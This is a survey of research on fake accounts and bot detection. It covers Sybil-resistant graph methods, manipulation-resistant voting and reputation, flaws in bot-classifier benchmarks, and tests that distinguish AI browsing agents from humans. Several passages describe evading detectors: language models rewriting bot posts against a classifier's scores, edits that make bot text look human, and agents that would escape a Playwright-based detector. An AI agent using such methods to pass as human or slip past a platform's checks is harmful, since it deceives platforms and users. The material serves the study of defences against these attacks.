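In SybilGuard, each account sends a route through the network. An account decides in advance which link a route will leave by, based on the link it arrives by, so two routes that cross the same link in the same direction stay together from then on. An account accepts a newcomer if their routes meet. If the routes of two honest accounts are long enough, they will very probably meet, as in the birthday paradox. A fake's route has to cross an attack edge to reach the honest accounts, and there it merges with the routes of other fakes. Only one identity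 can register on each route, so a few attack edges admit only a limited number of fakes.

In a simulated network of a million honest accounts, SybilGuard accepted nearly 2,000 fakes per attack edge and could not limit the total above about 15,000 attack edges. SybilLimit accepted about ten per attack edge and could still limit the total with up to roughly 100,000 attack edges.

Both methods also need the honest part of the network to be well connected, so that a random walk's position soon stops depending on where it began. Yu and colleagues checked this on data from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of computer science publications, and found that 10 to 20 steps were enough. They did not test whether fakes have few honest friends.

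Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, tested it on Renren, then the largest social network in China, with 120 million users. They examined 667,723 accounts that Renren had banned as fakes. Between 70% and 80% of these (the paper's figures vary) had no links to other fakes. The rest formed 7,094 separate clusters, each with more links to ordinary users than among its own members.

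The largest cluster contained 63,541 fakes, with 134,941 links among them and 9.8 million attack edges. At SybilLimit's rate of ten fakes per attack edge, those edges would let in about 98 million fakes. That rate comes from a smaller network, but a limit anywhere near 98 million would be useless.

The assumption failed because Renren's users accepted strangers. They approved 26% of the fakes' friend requests on average, compared with 79% of ordinary users' requests, and attackers made up for the lower rate by sending more. The attackers' software looked for popular users, who were more likely to accept. Some fakes became popular enough that the software sent them requests from other fakes, which explains why links between fakes appeared at random points in an account's life and not all at the start.

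Yu and colleagues intended their method for networks with much stronger trust than a click on "accept" implies. The Renren result is therefore consistent with their theorem, but it shows that a platform cannot assume its friendship graph meets the theorem's conditions. The sample includes only fakes that Renren caught, and cleverer ones may have had different friends. The fakes in the sample were easy to recognise by their behaviour. In a test on 2,000 accounts, simple thresholds on friend requests and mutual friends caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary users.

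### Votes and ratings under many names

Many platforms use likes as votes. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2008) asked which voting rules give nobody a reason to vote more than once or to abstain. He answered this for rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike, including rules that use chance.

If two options, a and b, have one vote each, a rule that treats them alike must give each a 50% chance of winning. Suppose a then receives 99 more votes. If these raised a's chance, its single supporter could have cast them under false names, so the rule would reward cheating. If they lowered it, some of a's supporters would do better not to vote. The chance therefore stays at 50%, and the same argument applies to extra votes for b. Such a rule can follow the voters when they all agree, but if a million vote for a and one votes for b, it must toss a coin. With more than two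 options, the rule can only choose two at random and decide between them in the same way, or ignore the votes.

This assumes that extra votes are free. Suppose each extra vote for an option raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, and a voter would pay £10 to see that option win. An extra vote is then worth 10p to that voter, who has no reason to cast it if a false name costs 20p. Wagman and Conitzer (2008) proved in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* that when extra votes carry a cost, the best rule for two options picks the majority's choice with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

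The guarantee becomes much weaker if voters can share the cost. A hundred supporters would together gain £10 from a vote that costs 20p. An advertiser with £1,000 at stake has the same incentive as those hundred supporters and doesn't need to organise anyone.

Recommender systems have an advantage over elections, because the person who receives a recommendation may later rate the item. *The Influence Limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) uses these later ratings to decide how much weight other raters deserve. A new rater starts with a very small reputation, which limits how far their ratings can move a prediction. When the recipient rates an item, the system rewards raters who moved the prediction closer to the recipient's opinion and penalises those who moved it away.

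No rater can do more net damage than their starting reputation allows. An attacker can build up a reputation by rating honestly and then lie, but the honest ratings will already have done nearly as much good as the lies can do harm, or more. To keep the total damage from n fakes below c, the system can give each rater a starting reputation of c/n.

This protection also delays the influence of honest newcomers. Suppose the system is designed for 10,000 fakes and allows one unit of damage, so a new rater starts with a reputation of 0.0001. If each honest rating would improve the prediction by 0.1 units at full weight, the rater's reputation grows by 10% each time and takes 97 ratings to reach full influence. With a design for only 100 fakes, it would take 49. Until then, ratings that would have improved the prediction have little effect on it.

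Resnick and Sami (2008), in *The Information Cost of Manipulation-Resistance in Recommender Systems*, showed that every system with such a guarantee must discard information from each genuine rater, and that the amount discarded grows at least as fast as log(n/c). This loss rises slowly with the number of fakes but never disappears. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, observes that existing systems often rely on secrecy, low stakes or side information about malicious users instead of a proof.

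### When a cost keeps fakes out

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explained how a qualification can inform employers even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that getting it is worth the time, effort and money for able workers but not for less able ones. The equivalent condition for accounts is that the signal costs a genuine user less than the account is worth to them, but costs an operator more than a fake account would earn.

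A flat fee often fails this test. If every account costs £5, an operator who earns £3 per fake will stay away, but so will a genuine user who values the account at £2. An operator who earns £20 per fake will pay. Signals that genuine users produce anyway, such as years of messages with friends, are more promising, but new users don't have them yet. Reviewing earlier work on cheap pseudonyms, *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) notes that communities then have to distrust newcomers, which is inefficient.

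*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models what happens after a classifier becomes public. Each account can pay to change its features and does so if acceptance is worth the expense. Suppose genuine accounts score 60 on some measure of history, fakes score 40, and each extra point costs £1. If acceptance is worth £15, fakes will go no higher than 55, and a threshold of 56 excludes them without requiring genuine accounts to spend anything.

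If acceptance is worth £30, the threshold has to be above 70. A threshold of 71 keeps out the fakes, but every genuine user must then spend £11 to get in. If fakes also start at 60 and face the same prices, no threshold separates them from genuine users, just as no detector can tell fake accounts from genuine ones when their logs have the same distribution.

Prost studies a score equal to the lowest of several signals, which forces an attacker to raise all the weak ones. Under a weighted sum, the attacker can instead raise whichever signal costs least to inflate. In his linear model, either some mix of tricks raises every signal by more than the mix costs, or the attacker's gain cannot exceed the gap between the account's honest signals. In simulations on synthetic data, networks of fake accounts lost rank under this method once they grew beyond a small size, but honest accounts' ranks also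 reflected their quality less well.

#### Costs that grow with time

An attacker may need to keep fake identities active for months. In *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) define C(s, T) as the least an attacker must spend to have as much influence as s ordinary participants in each of T successive periods. They ask when C(s, T) grows in proportion to s × T.

They prove that it cannot do so if the resource behind the influence has four properties: an attacker can divide it among accounts, move it between them and reuse it in the next period, and the total influence depends only on the total amount of the resource. Money on deposit and computer hardware both have these properties. In the proof, the attacker buys enough of the resource for s participants once and keeps it. If each account requires a £10 deposit, 1,000 accounts cost £10,000 whether the attacker runs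 them for a day or a year, apart from the expense of managing them. Over a year, that is less than 3p per account per day. If the £10 were a daily charge, the bill for the year would be £3.65 million.

The paper describes the first case as influence at "vanishing marginal cost", but a thousand accounts still cost a thousand times as much as one. The cost is just no longer multiplied by time. In the paper's example, a company runs about 300,000 validators on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network that requires a deposit of 32 units of its currency for each. The deposits total 9.6 million units, about 8% of the total supply.

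A resource that lacks one of the four properties isn't necessarily safe either. Suppose an account's influence equals the square root of its deposit, so that total influence no longer depends only on the total deposit. One account with a deposit of 100 then has an influence of 10, but splitting that deposit among 100 accounts gives them a combined influence of 100, which makes fakes more attractive.

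Maleki and colleagues show that cost grows in proportion to s × T if three conditions all hold. Each account needs its own channel with a limited rate of output, the output of one channel cannot count for two accounts, and nothing carries over to the next period. They treat activity tied to a particular device as meeting these conditions. They treat human participation the same way, because people can do only a limited amount in an hour and cannot save attention for later.

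#### Hiring attention

The model leaves out outsourcing and identity markets, but people can sell their attention. Suppose a platform requires each account to complete a ten-second task every day that only a human can do. An operator with 1,000 accounts needs about 1,014 hours of work a year. The cost grows with both accounts and days, as the theorem predicts, but at £3 an hour it is only £3,042, or about £3 per account. A genuine user who values their time at £12 an hour spends about £12 worth of time on the task. Per account, the task costs the genuine user four times as much as the operator, which is the opposite of what Spence's condition requires.

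Maleki and colleagues also state that s accounts need s separate people. This is true only if one person cannot serve several accounts in turn. In the example, a worker could complete the task for 2,880 accounts in an eight-hour day. In the same way, a slow phone can collect identities when a system tests them one after another. The platform could prevent this by making everyone do the task at the same moment, though some people would be asleep, or by tying each account to one person, which requires an authority.

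An operator may not even have to pay for human attention. Yu and colleagues note that attackers can copy CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant for humans, onto their own websites and have visitors solve them to get in. If software can do the task, the cost no longer depends on human time. Human attention therefore meets the theorem's conditions only when each account needs its own person and software cannot replace that person. Even then, hiring that attention has to cost more than a fake account earns.

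### Where a platform could get the missing facts

A trusted authority, such as a government or an organisation that issues personhood credentials, could confirm that each account belongs to a different person. This would make a count of accounts reliable, but certified people could still rent out their accounts or sell likes.

A trusted starting account is easier to find for some objectives than for others. In a personalised feed, the viewer is a natural choice, because an attacker gains nothing by deceiving their own feed. The platform can give more weight to likes from accounts connected to the viewer's history. A public like count or a payment scheme for creators has no single viewer, so the platform must choose trusted accounts for everyone. Genuine users with no links to those accounts would score as badly as fakes. If the trusted accounts accept strangers as readily as Renren's users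 did, many fakes would also score well.

A platform that relies on cost to tell genuine accounts from automated ones needs to know what a signal costs a genuine user and what it costs an operator who buys it in bulk. The log contains neither price, so the platform would have to learn the bulk price from the market where operators buy accounts and labour, and check it again whenever it raises the reward.

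## How account classifiers score on labelled datasets

Bot classifiers also depend on facts from outside the log. Someone has to supply accounts labelled "bot" or "human", and a learning algorithm then finds combinations of signals that predict the labels. Many published classifiers correctly label more than 95% of their test accounts. If they did as well on a live platform, a ranking system could ignore engagement from the accounts they flag, and the mathematical bounds on detection would matter little for today's bots.

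The labels mostly record whether software runs an account, so "authentic" here means that a human runs it, even if that person is paid or insincere. The public datasets also lack most of what a platform records privately, such as network addresses or mouse and keyboard traces.

### Four kinds of classifier

The simplest classifiers use an account's history and profile. In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) turned each Twitter account into 24 numbers, including its age, its posts per day, its ratio of accounts followed to followers and the share of digits in its name. A decision tree sorts accounts with yes-or-no questions about these numbers. The first question might be whether an account is more than five years old, and the next, for younger accounts, whether it has more than 50 followers. The tree's score for an account is the share of bots among the training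 accounts with the same answers. Because a single tree easily fits chance patterns in its training data, Katyal used a random forest, which averages the scores of many trees, in this case 300, each built from a different random sample.

Text classifiers use what an account writes. Some count surface features such as links, hashtags and capital letters. Others use a language model to measure how predictable the wording is, because machine-written text tends to be more predictable. This method needs no labelled examples. A third approach further trains an existing language model on messages labelled "human" or "AI". *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) does this, then averages the scores of an account's messages to classify the account.

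Graph neural networks also use the links between accounts. *Improving Fake Profile Detection Through Multimodal Learning and Research-Guided Feature Integration* (Hirwa, Dahunsi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each account starts with a list of numbers summarising its profile and posts. The network updates an account's list by combining it with the average list of the accounts it follows and the average list of its followers, using a different weight for each. Suppose each list has only one number. Account A starts at 0.5, the accounts it follows average 0.8 and its followers average 0.2. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, A's new number is 0.30 + 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.56. A second round brings in information from accounts two links away, because the numbers of A's neighbours now reflect their own neighbours. Training adjusts the weights so that the final numbers predict the labels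 as well as possible. Unlike SybilLimit, which also uses links, a graph neural network comes with no guarantee about how many fakes it will accept.

Language models can also classify accounts. In *What Does the Bot Say?*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT a written description of each account and 16 labelled examples, then asked whether the account was a bot. On the TwiBot-20 dataset, ChatGPT classified 77% of accounts correctly from their profile data but only 57% from their posts. The researchers then trained five versions on 1,000 labelled accounts, gave each version different information and combined their answers by vote. This method classified 90% of accounts correctly on TwiBot-20 and 77% on a later dataset, TwiBot-22.

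Feng and colleagues also used language models to disguise bots. One model rewrote a bot's posts repeatedly, using a classifier's score for each draft to improve the next. The models also suggested accounts to follow or unfollow. These changes reduced the performance of existing detectors by up to 29.6%. The language models used for both detection and disguise are now well out of date.

### From Botometer to TwiBot-22

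Botometer, released in 2014 as BotOrNot, let people who could not build a classifier detect bots. According to *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study of Twitter bots during the COVID-19 pandemic, it computes more than 1,000 features from an account's profile, friends, network, timing, language and emotional tone, and turns them into a score between 0 and 1. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) report in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* that by July 2020 a Google Scholar search for the tool's two names returned 918 results.

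The Cresci-2017 dataset was a harder test because, alongside older kinds of spam bot, it contained "social spambots" designed to look like ordinary users. One group of these had promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome in 2014. Katyal notes that classifiers built for the older bots did much worse on the new ones. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a test in which crowdworkers labelled fewer than 24% of social spambots correctly.

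TwiBot-20 made it easier to study the links between accounts. It contains 229,573 users and about 33 million tweets, collected by following connections outwards from well-known Twitter users. Only a small fraction of the users are labelled. TwiBot-22 expanded the labelled set to about a million accounts, 86% of them human. Checking that many accounts by hand was impractical, so the labels come from imperfect automatic rules, a method called weak labelling.

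Qiao and colleagues built BotSim-24 to represent bots that use language models. It combines 1,907 real Reddit users with 1,000 bots in a simulation of six news forums. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the bots' posts and chose which messages they replied to. The researchers also gave the bots posting rates and other statistics modelled on those of real users. Because they created the bots, they know the bot labels are correct.

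They then ran the same classifiers on all these datasets. The table shows F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) multiplied by 100. RoBERTa is a language model trained further to classify text, and BotRGCN is a graph neural network.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Random forest on account data | RoBERTa on text | BotRGCN with links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2017 | People | 81 | 97 | No link data |
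| TwiBot-20 | People | 85 | 87 | 87 |
| TwiBot-22 | Automatic rules | 30 | 48 | 58 |
| BotSim-24 | Simulation | 72 | 31 | 87 |

Scores on TwiBot-22 are much lower, partly because F1 depends on the base rate. A detector that catches 80% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of people has an F1 of 84 if half the accounts are bots, but 66 if 14% are. Accuracy, by contrast, can look misleadingly high when bots are rare. On TwiBot-22 as a whole, a rule that called every account human would be 86% accurate and catch no bots.

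The base rate is only part of the explanation. Hirwa and colleagues sampled 30,000 accounts from TwiBot-22, starting with equal numbers of people and bots, and measured AUC, which does not depend on the base rate. A classifier using only account data such as age, follower counts and posting frequency scored 0.756. Adding text and profile pictures did not change the score, and a graph neural network scored 0.739. The graph result probably understates how much links between accounts can help, because sampling 30,000 accounts from a million removed most of their connections.

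### Results from 2026

Katyal's random forest used similar account data and scored an AUC of 0.977 on a dataset of 1,387 people and 1,045 bots from Twitter in 2017 and 2018. A classifier using only text scored 0.830, and one using both text and account data scored 0.981. Katyal describes the combined model as statistically indistinguishable from the one using only account data, but the difference was significant in a test in the same paper (p = 0.008). It is still too small to matter much in practice.

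The text classifier used only 12 simple measurements, such as word and hashtag counts, from an account's biography and a single post. The comparison therefore shows that a rich account history is more informative than a crude summary of a biography and one post, but not that history is more informative than text in general.

Katyal also tested the text classifier on bBots' posts edited to look more like people's. A program limited the links, hashtags and mentions in each bot's post to numbers typical of human posts, and removed runs of capital letters and repeated exclamation marks. These edits lowered the classifier's AUC from 0.842 to 0.785 on a separate set of 730 test accounts. A language model could have changed the vocabulary and phrasing as well, but the program did not use one. In a harsher test, Katyal replaced the bots' text measurements with values drawn from human accounts, and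 the AUC fell to 0.466, close to the 0.5 expected when two groups have the same distribution.

The history classifier's score stayed at 0.981 throughout because the classifier doesn't use the text of posts. To test it properly, an attacker would have to change the account's history, for example by buying an old account. Katyal acknowledges that a market for such accounts exists. Account age is therefore a costly signal of the kind Spence described, but operators can fake it.

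*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier designed for bots that use language models. GPT-2, an early language model, turns the words in an account's profile into a list of numbers. The classifier also represents the account's activity as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply. A compression program shortens a repetitive string, such as one that repeats OR many times, more than an irregular one, so the compressed length measures how regular the behaviour is. Two existing detectors estimate whether AI wrote the posts. A small neural network then combines all this information with the account's profile data.

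TRACE-Bot was 98.46% accurate on Fox8-23, a dataset of 1,140 people and 1,140 Twitter bots, and 97.50% accurate on BotSim-24. With profile information alone, it was 98.46% accurate on Fox8-23 and 99.00% accurate on BotSim-24, so adding the analysis of posts and activity made no difference to accuracy on the first dataset and lowered it by 1.5 percentage points on the second. Without profile information, accuracy fell to 92.76% on Fox8-23 and 78.25% on BotSim-24. These results support using profile data on these two datasets, but they don't show that the classifier recognises the behaviour of language models.

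Trokhymovych and colleagues focused on text and made their training examples harder. They collected 73,521 messages by real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. For each message, they gave a language model the discussion the user had replied to and a description of the user based on earlier conversations. In one of two set-ups, they also gave it five similar discussions in which the user had taken part. The model then wrote a reply of about the same length in that user's style. Using two models and both set-ups, they produced 263,594 pairs of human and AI messages.

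On held-out messages from this collection, the best classifier had an AUC of 0.969. Imitations were harder to detect when they came from the larger model, or when the model was given examples of the user's earlier replies. Short messages were harder to classify than long ones. On individual messages from Fox8-23, the AUC was about 0.72, but when the researchers averaged the scores of all an account's messages, one of their classifiers reached 0.989.

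This improvement agrees with the statistical argument that many weak clues can add up to strong evidence. If messages were independent and their scores followed bell curves, 20 messages would raise an AUC of 0.72 to about 0.995. Trokhymovych and colleagues measured about 0.97 with 20 messages, which suggests that messages from the same account partly repeat the same evidence. Their result is more convincing than TRACE-Bot's in one respect, because the classifier was trained on Reddit and Telegram and so could not have learned peculiarities of the Twitter dataset it was tested on.

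But the Fox8-23 bots were relatively easy to find. The dataset's creators identified them from posts that revealed their use of AI, and the models behind them are now old. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that detectors that score highly on Fox8-23 may struggle with more advanced bots.

*Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?* (Ng and Carley, 2025) shows how an older detector can miss new bots that are still distinctive. Ng and Carley simulated 45,745 accounts with GPT-4.1 mini and scored them with a detector that had been about 90% accurate on earlier data. It gave them an average bot score of only 0.36 out of 1. But the generated posts contained about twice as many first-person pronouns as posts by real people or older bots, almost four times as many hashtags, and almost no abusive words. A detector trained on these accounts could probably have caught them. More detailed instructions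 to the model reduced some of these differences, so a detector that relied on them might not work for long.

### What classifiers learn from the labels

A classifier can score well on a dataset by learning how researchers collected it. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) investigated this by training decision trees with at most four levels of questions on 11 Twitter datasets. On Cresci-2017, a single yes-or-no question was 98% accurate, two percentage points below the best published classifier.

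Checking whether an account had posted the word "earthquake" was one way to tell people from bots in Cresci-2017. This worked because the dataset's human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, which had contacted people who used that word. The same check would be useless for finding bots elsewhere.

On TwiBot-20, Hays and colleagues achieved 82% accuracy, five percentage points below the best classifier, by checking only whether Twitter had verified the account. The dataset's creators had started their search from well-known, verified users and automatically labelled verified accounts as human. They relied on crowdworkers to label the other accounts and discarded those with too much disagreement, which removed some of the hardest cases from the test.

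If simple rules work because bots are easy to recognise, a classifier trained on some datasets should also work on others. Hays and colleagues trained random forests on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out. Balanced accuracy was 55% on TwiBot-20, where guessing would give 50%. It reached 84% on Cresci-2017, but that dataset shares accounts or collection methods with some of the others. The forests used at most four basic counts, such as followers and tweets, so the experiment does not rule out better transfer from richer data, which Trokhymovych and colleagues achieved on Fox8-23.

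Even bots of the same type differed between datasets. A small decision tree identified which of seven datasets a spam bot came from with a balanced accuracy of 75%, compared with about 14% for guessing. Training a classifier on more datasets may therefore help it recognise the bots in each of them without helping it detect bots in a new dataset.

Similar concerns apply to Katyal's data, in which Twitter had verified 46% of the people but only 1% of the bots. The geometric mean of the follower counts was about 9,800 for the people and 175 for the bots. Many of the human accounts were evidently much more prominent than an ordinary user's, so part of the task was to separate well-known accounts from obscure ones. Removing the verified badge and the other profile-completeness features lowered the AUC by only about 0.001, but follower counts and account age could supply much of the same information.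 X has sold verification since late 2022, so the badge is now weaker evidence that an account belongs to a person.

People labelled Katyal's accounts by examining their profiles. If they treated an empty biography or a default picture as a sign of automation, a classifier using those features could learn to reproduce their mistakes, just as the AI reporter trained on human verdicts could.

Fox8-23 has a different possible shortcut. Its human accounts came from datasets compiled no later than 2019, while its bots were active in 2023. Any account created after 2019 must therefore be a bot, and creation date is one of the profile features TRACE-Bot uses. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much this feature contributed. In BotSim-24, a language model wrote the bots' usernames and descriptions, whereas real people wrote their own. This may explain why classification using TRACE-Bot's profile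 data was 99% accurate on that dataset, while Qiao and colleagues' random forest, which used only numerical data, was 76% accurate.

Poor labels can also make a good classifier look bad. Suppose a fraction e of the bots and the same fraction of the people in a balanced test set have the wrong label, and that these errors are random. If A is a classifier's true AUC, its measured AUC is

AUC measured = ½ + (1 − 2e)(A − ½)

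With a label error rate of e = 0.232, a classifier with a true AUC of 0.977 would score 0.756. Errors at that rate would explain the whole difference between Katyal's result and the one Hirwa and colleagues obtained on TwiBot-22. There is no evidence that TwiBot-22 contains that many errors, and its bots may be harder to recognise. Without reliable labels, we cannot tell from the score alone which explanation is correct.

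### When bots are rare

A classifier that performs as well on a platform as it did in testing will still be wrong about a larger share of the accounts it flags if bots are rarer there than in the test data. Suppose a detector correctly identifies 98.46% of bots and 98.46% of people, matching TRACE-Bot's accuracy on Fox8-23. If 5% of 10,000 accounts are bots, it flags 492 of the 500 bots and 146 of the 9,500 people, so about 77% of the flagged accounts are bots. If 1% are bots, it flags 98 bots and 152 people, and that share falls to 39%.

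The same calculation for Katyal's classifiers, using their error rates on the 730 test accounts, gives the following precision.

| Detector | Half are bots | 5% are bots | 1% are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.46% correct for both groups | 98% | 77% | 39% |
| Katyal's account-history model | 96% | 58% | 21% |
| Katyal's text model | 84% | 22% | 5% |

Small test sets make these figures uncertain. The rates that Wang and colleagues report for Fox8-23 imply that TRACE-Bot wrongly flagged four of 228 people. With so few errors, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 4.4%. If 1% of accounts were automated, precision could then range from 18% to 67%.

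At that base rate, a detector that catches nearly every bot could wrongly flag no more than about one person in 900 if 90% of the accounts it flags are to be bots. A test with 228 people is far too small to show that a detector meets this limit. A stricter threshold would reduce false positives but miss more bots, and the platform would still need thousands of correctly labelled human accounts to check the result.

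A ranking system could reduce the weight of each like according to the probability that it came from a bot, which would avoid a yes-or-no decision. That probability also needs adjusting for the base rate. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of bots and people gives an account a 90% chance of being a bot, the odds that it is a bot are nine to one. On a platform where 1% of accounts are bots, those odds become 9 × 1/99, or one to 11, a probability of about 8%. Without the adjustment, the system would remove 90% of the weight of a like that has about a 92% chance of coming from a person.

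To make the adjustment, the platform needs to know its base rate, which it can't get by counting flagged accounts. If 1% of accounts were bots, the detector in the first row of the table would flag 2.5% of all accounts. The platform could correct this count if it knew the detector's error rates on its own users, but measuring those rates requires ground truth.

### The dispute over Botometer

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts, including those of politicians whose identities were not in doubt. They collected daily scores for three months in 2019 for members of the US Congress and the German parliament, bots that were mostly self-declared, and accounts that Botometer's developers had used to train it. Botometer's AUC for distinguishing politicians from the main group of bots was 0.93 for the US politicians but 0.77 for the German ones.

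They then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, a figure from the developers' research, and flagged every account with a score above 0.76, as an earlier study of German politics had done. In the combined data, 59% of the flagged accounts were bots, and Botometer missed about 80% of the bots. With the German politicians and the main group of bots, only 24% of the flagged accounts were bots, and Botometer missed about 90% of the bots.

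These errors can seriously distort estimates of how common bots are. In the combined data, counting flagged accounts would give an estimate of about 5% bots when the true figure was 15%. The same method would also give an estimate above zero even if there were no bots, because it wrongly flagged about 2.5% of people.

The scores also changed over time. During the three months, 27% of the main group of bots scored above 0.76 at some times and below it at others, compared with 0.6% of the US politicians. A study that collected scores on a single day could therefore classify many of the same bots differently if repeated a week later.

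According to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. The two critics checked the 27 politicians Botometer had flagged and found only one plausible case, an account that automatically copied posts from Facebook. Most of the others had hardly posted during the study. Partial automation therefore explains very few of the errors in this sample, although the objection was reasonable in principle, since a politician's account can be under honest control, and in that sense genuine, while software publishes some of its posts.

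The developers had also advised against treating every account above an arbitrary score as a bot, so the researchers who used the tool are partly responsible for many of the mistakes. But anyone who wants to count or remove bots has to choose a cutoff, and a score that changes with the language or level of activity is hard to interpret even without one.

A newer version of Botometer, released in 2020, addressed some of the criticisms. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* gives its AUC as 0.99, a substantial improvement on paper. A detector with that AUC could still wrongly flag 5% of people while catching 95% of bots. Its precision would then be 77% if 15% of accounts were bots, and 16% if 1% were. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept that the new version performs better overall, but argue that it still lacks adequate training data for languages other than English and may still give unstable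 scores.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend that researchers check a sample of both flagged and unflagged accounts by hand before using a detector on a new population. This would have exposed the errors on German politicians, whose identities are easy to confirm. The crowdworkers' poor results on social spambots suggest that checking by hand is less reliable for bots designed to pass as ordinary people. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser believe experienced researchers can do better by combining classifiers with a detailed investigation of each account, but doubt this is practical for very large datasets.

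## Laboratory tests of browsing traces and CAPTCHAs

Social media classifiers use an account's history, but a website can also examine a single visit as it happens, including how the pointer moves and how long each key is held down. In 2026, several research groups tested whether these data can distinguish people from AI agents. Here, "authentic" means that a human is operating the browser.

### What a website can record

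A website can collect some of the evidence before the page appears. The visitor's network address often shows whether the connection comes from a home or a data centre. The browser also starts an encrypted connection by listing the encryption methods it supports, and different programs send different lists. Once the page has loaded, a script can read the browser's version, the screen size, the installed fonts and the number of processor cores, which together form a browser fingerprint. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses from remote servers, always reported a screen of 1,280 by 960 pixels, which no other tool in their tests did.

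The same script can record behaviour. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, logged clicks, key presses and scrolling on a test site, and recorded the pointer's position about 60 times a second while it moved. Typing gives two basic measurements. If a visitor presses H, releases it after 90 milliseconds and presses I 70 milliseconds later, the hold time is 90 milliseconds and the gap between keys is 70. People often press the next key before releasing the last one, which makes the gap negative.

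### Adding a third class

Bot detectors usually choose between two labels, human and bot. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested how such detectors classify an AI agent. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's model Claude carried out ten web tasks, such as filling in a form, logging in and reading Wikipedia. Their human sessions came from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs. They simulated the bots by drawing a value for each feature, such as the length of a click, from an assumed distribution.

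The researchers trained four two-class detectors on the human sessions and simulated bots, then tested them on the agent sessions. A simple neural network labelled 39.1% of the agent sessions as human, a transformer (a more elaborate kind of neural network) 34.5%, and a random forest 30.0%. The fourth detector, which builds decision trees one after another, labelled none as human. The researchers then added "agent" as a third label and trained three types of detector on examples of all three classes. In 30 runs, no detector mislabelled an agent session.

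Choudhary and colleagues call the original error structural because two labels cannot represent three kinds of visitor, but their experiment does not show that the third label itself removed the error. The three-class detectors were also trained on agents, while the two-class detectors were not. The researchers accept that a two-class detector would catch agents if its training data labelled them as bots. The third label is still useful because it lets a site admit a shopping agent and block a scraper.

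The 39.1% and 34.5% figures probably depend on the simulated bots, although the paper also treats them as independent because the human and agent sessions were real. The two-class detectors learned to separate people from bots using the simulation, so different simulated bots could have led them to classify more or fewer agents as human.

### A trace of the software

The detector needed only two measurements to catch every agent: how often the browser reported pointer movement and how much the length of clicks varied. It did not need the four measurements designed to capture a pause while the model reasons and then a burst of actions, a rhythm the researchers had expected to distinguish agents. Claude's commands reached the browser through Playwright, a program for automating browsers, which does not produce the stream of small movements that a hand on a mouse does. The detector still caught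 all 524 sessions in which the agent replayed recorded human pointer paths, because Playwright was delivering the events.

Recall alone can be misleading in such tests. With a single measurement, the detector also caught every agent, but only because it labelled every session an agent, including those of all the people and bots. The detector's precision was therefore 33%.

Kang and colleagues give more direct evidence that the trace comes from the agent software and not from the model. They ran three agent programs, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, on the same language model, GPT-5.4-mini. A classifier that used only behaviour distinguished the three without error in 30 trials of each.

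Choudhary and colleagues tested only one model and one automation program, and they expect agents that send their input by another route to escape this detector. The people and the agent also had different tasks: the people solved CAPTCHAs with a mouse, which takes almost constant movement and no typing or scrolling, whereas the agent's tasks included both. When the researchers removed the typing and scrolling features, the detectors still found every agent. But the researchers kept the rate of pointer movement, which also depends on the task, since someone reading a long article may hardly touch the mouse. The human and agent sessions also came from different recording systems, and a detector could use that difference as a shortcut, just as the word "earthquake" separated people from bots in one Twitter dataset.

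### Seven agents and 56 students

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) avoided the mismatch by giving people and agents the same tasks. They built a website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and replied to a forum thread. Each of seven browsing agents made about 1,000 visits, and 56 undergraduates contributed 546 sessions on their own computers. The researchers extracted 418 browser features and 50 behavioural ones from each visit, trained a classifier on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest. The classifier had to distinguish agents from people and identify which agent made each automated visit. The researchers repeated the test, leaving each task in turn out of the training data. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

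| Information used | Same tasks in training and test | Task absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser properties | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Browser properties did worst because they mostly describe the computer. Three of the agents (Claude, Browser Use and OpenAI's Atlas) ran on the same Mac and produced identical fingerprints, so no classifier could separate them by fingerprint alone. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but only because the students used different machines. An agent running in a student's own browser could have much the same fingerprint as the student.

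Behaviour differed far more. The agents' pointers jumped to each target, while the students' moved across the screen to reach it. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Perplexity's Comet pasted text into forms. Manus, an agent owned by Meta, pressed keys one at a time, held each for 53 milliseconds on average and left only 1.4 milliseconds before the next. Claude normally filled a whole field at once, but typed when instructed to.

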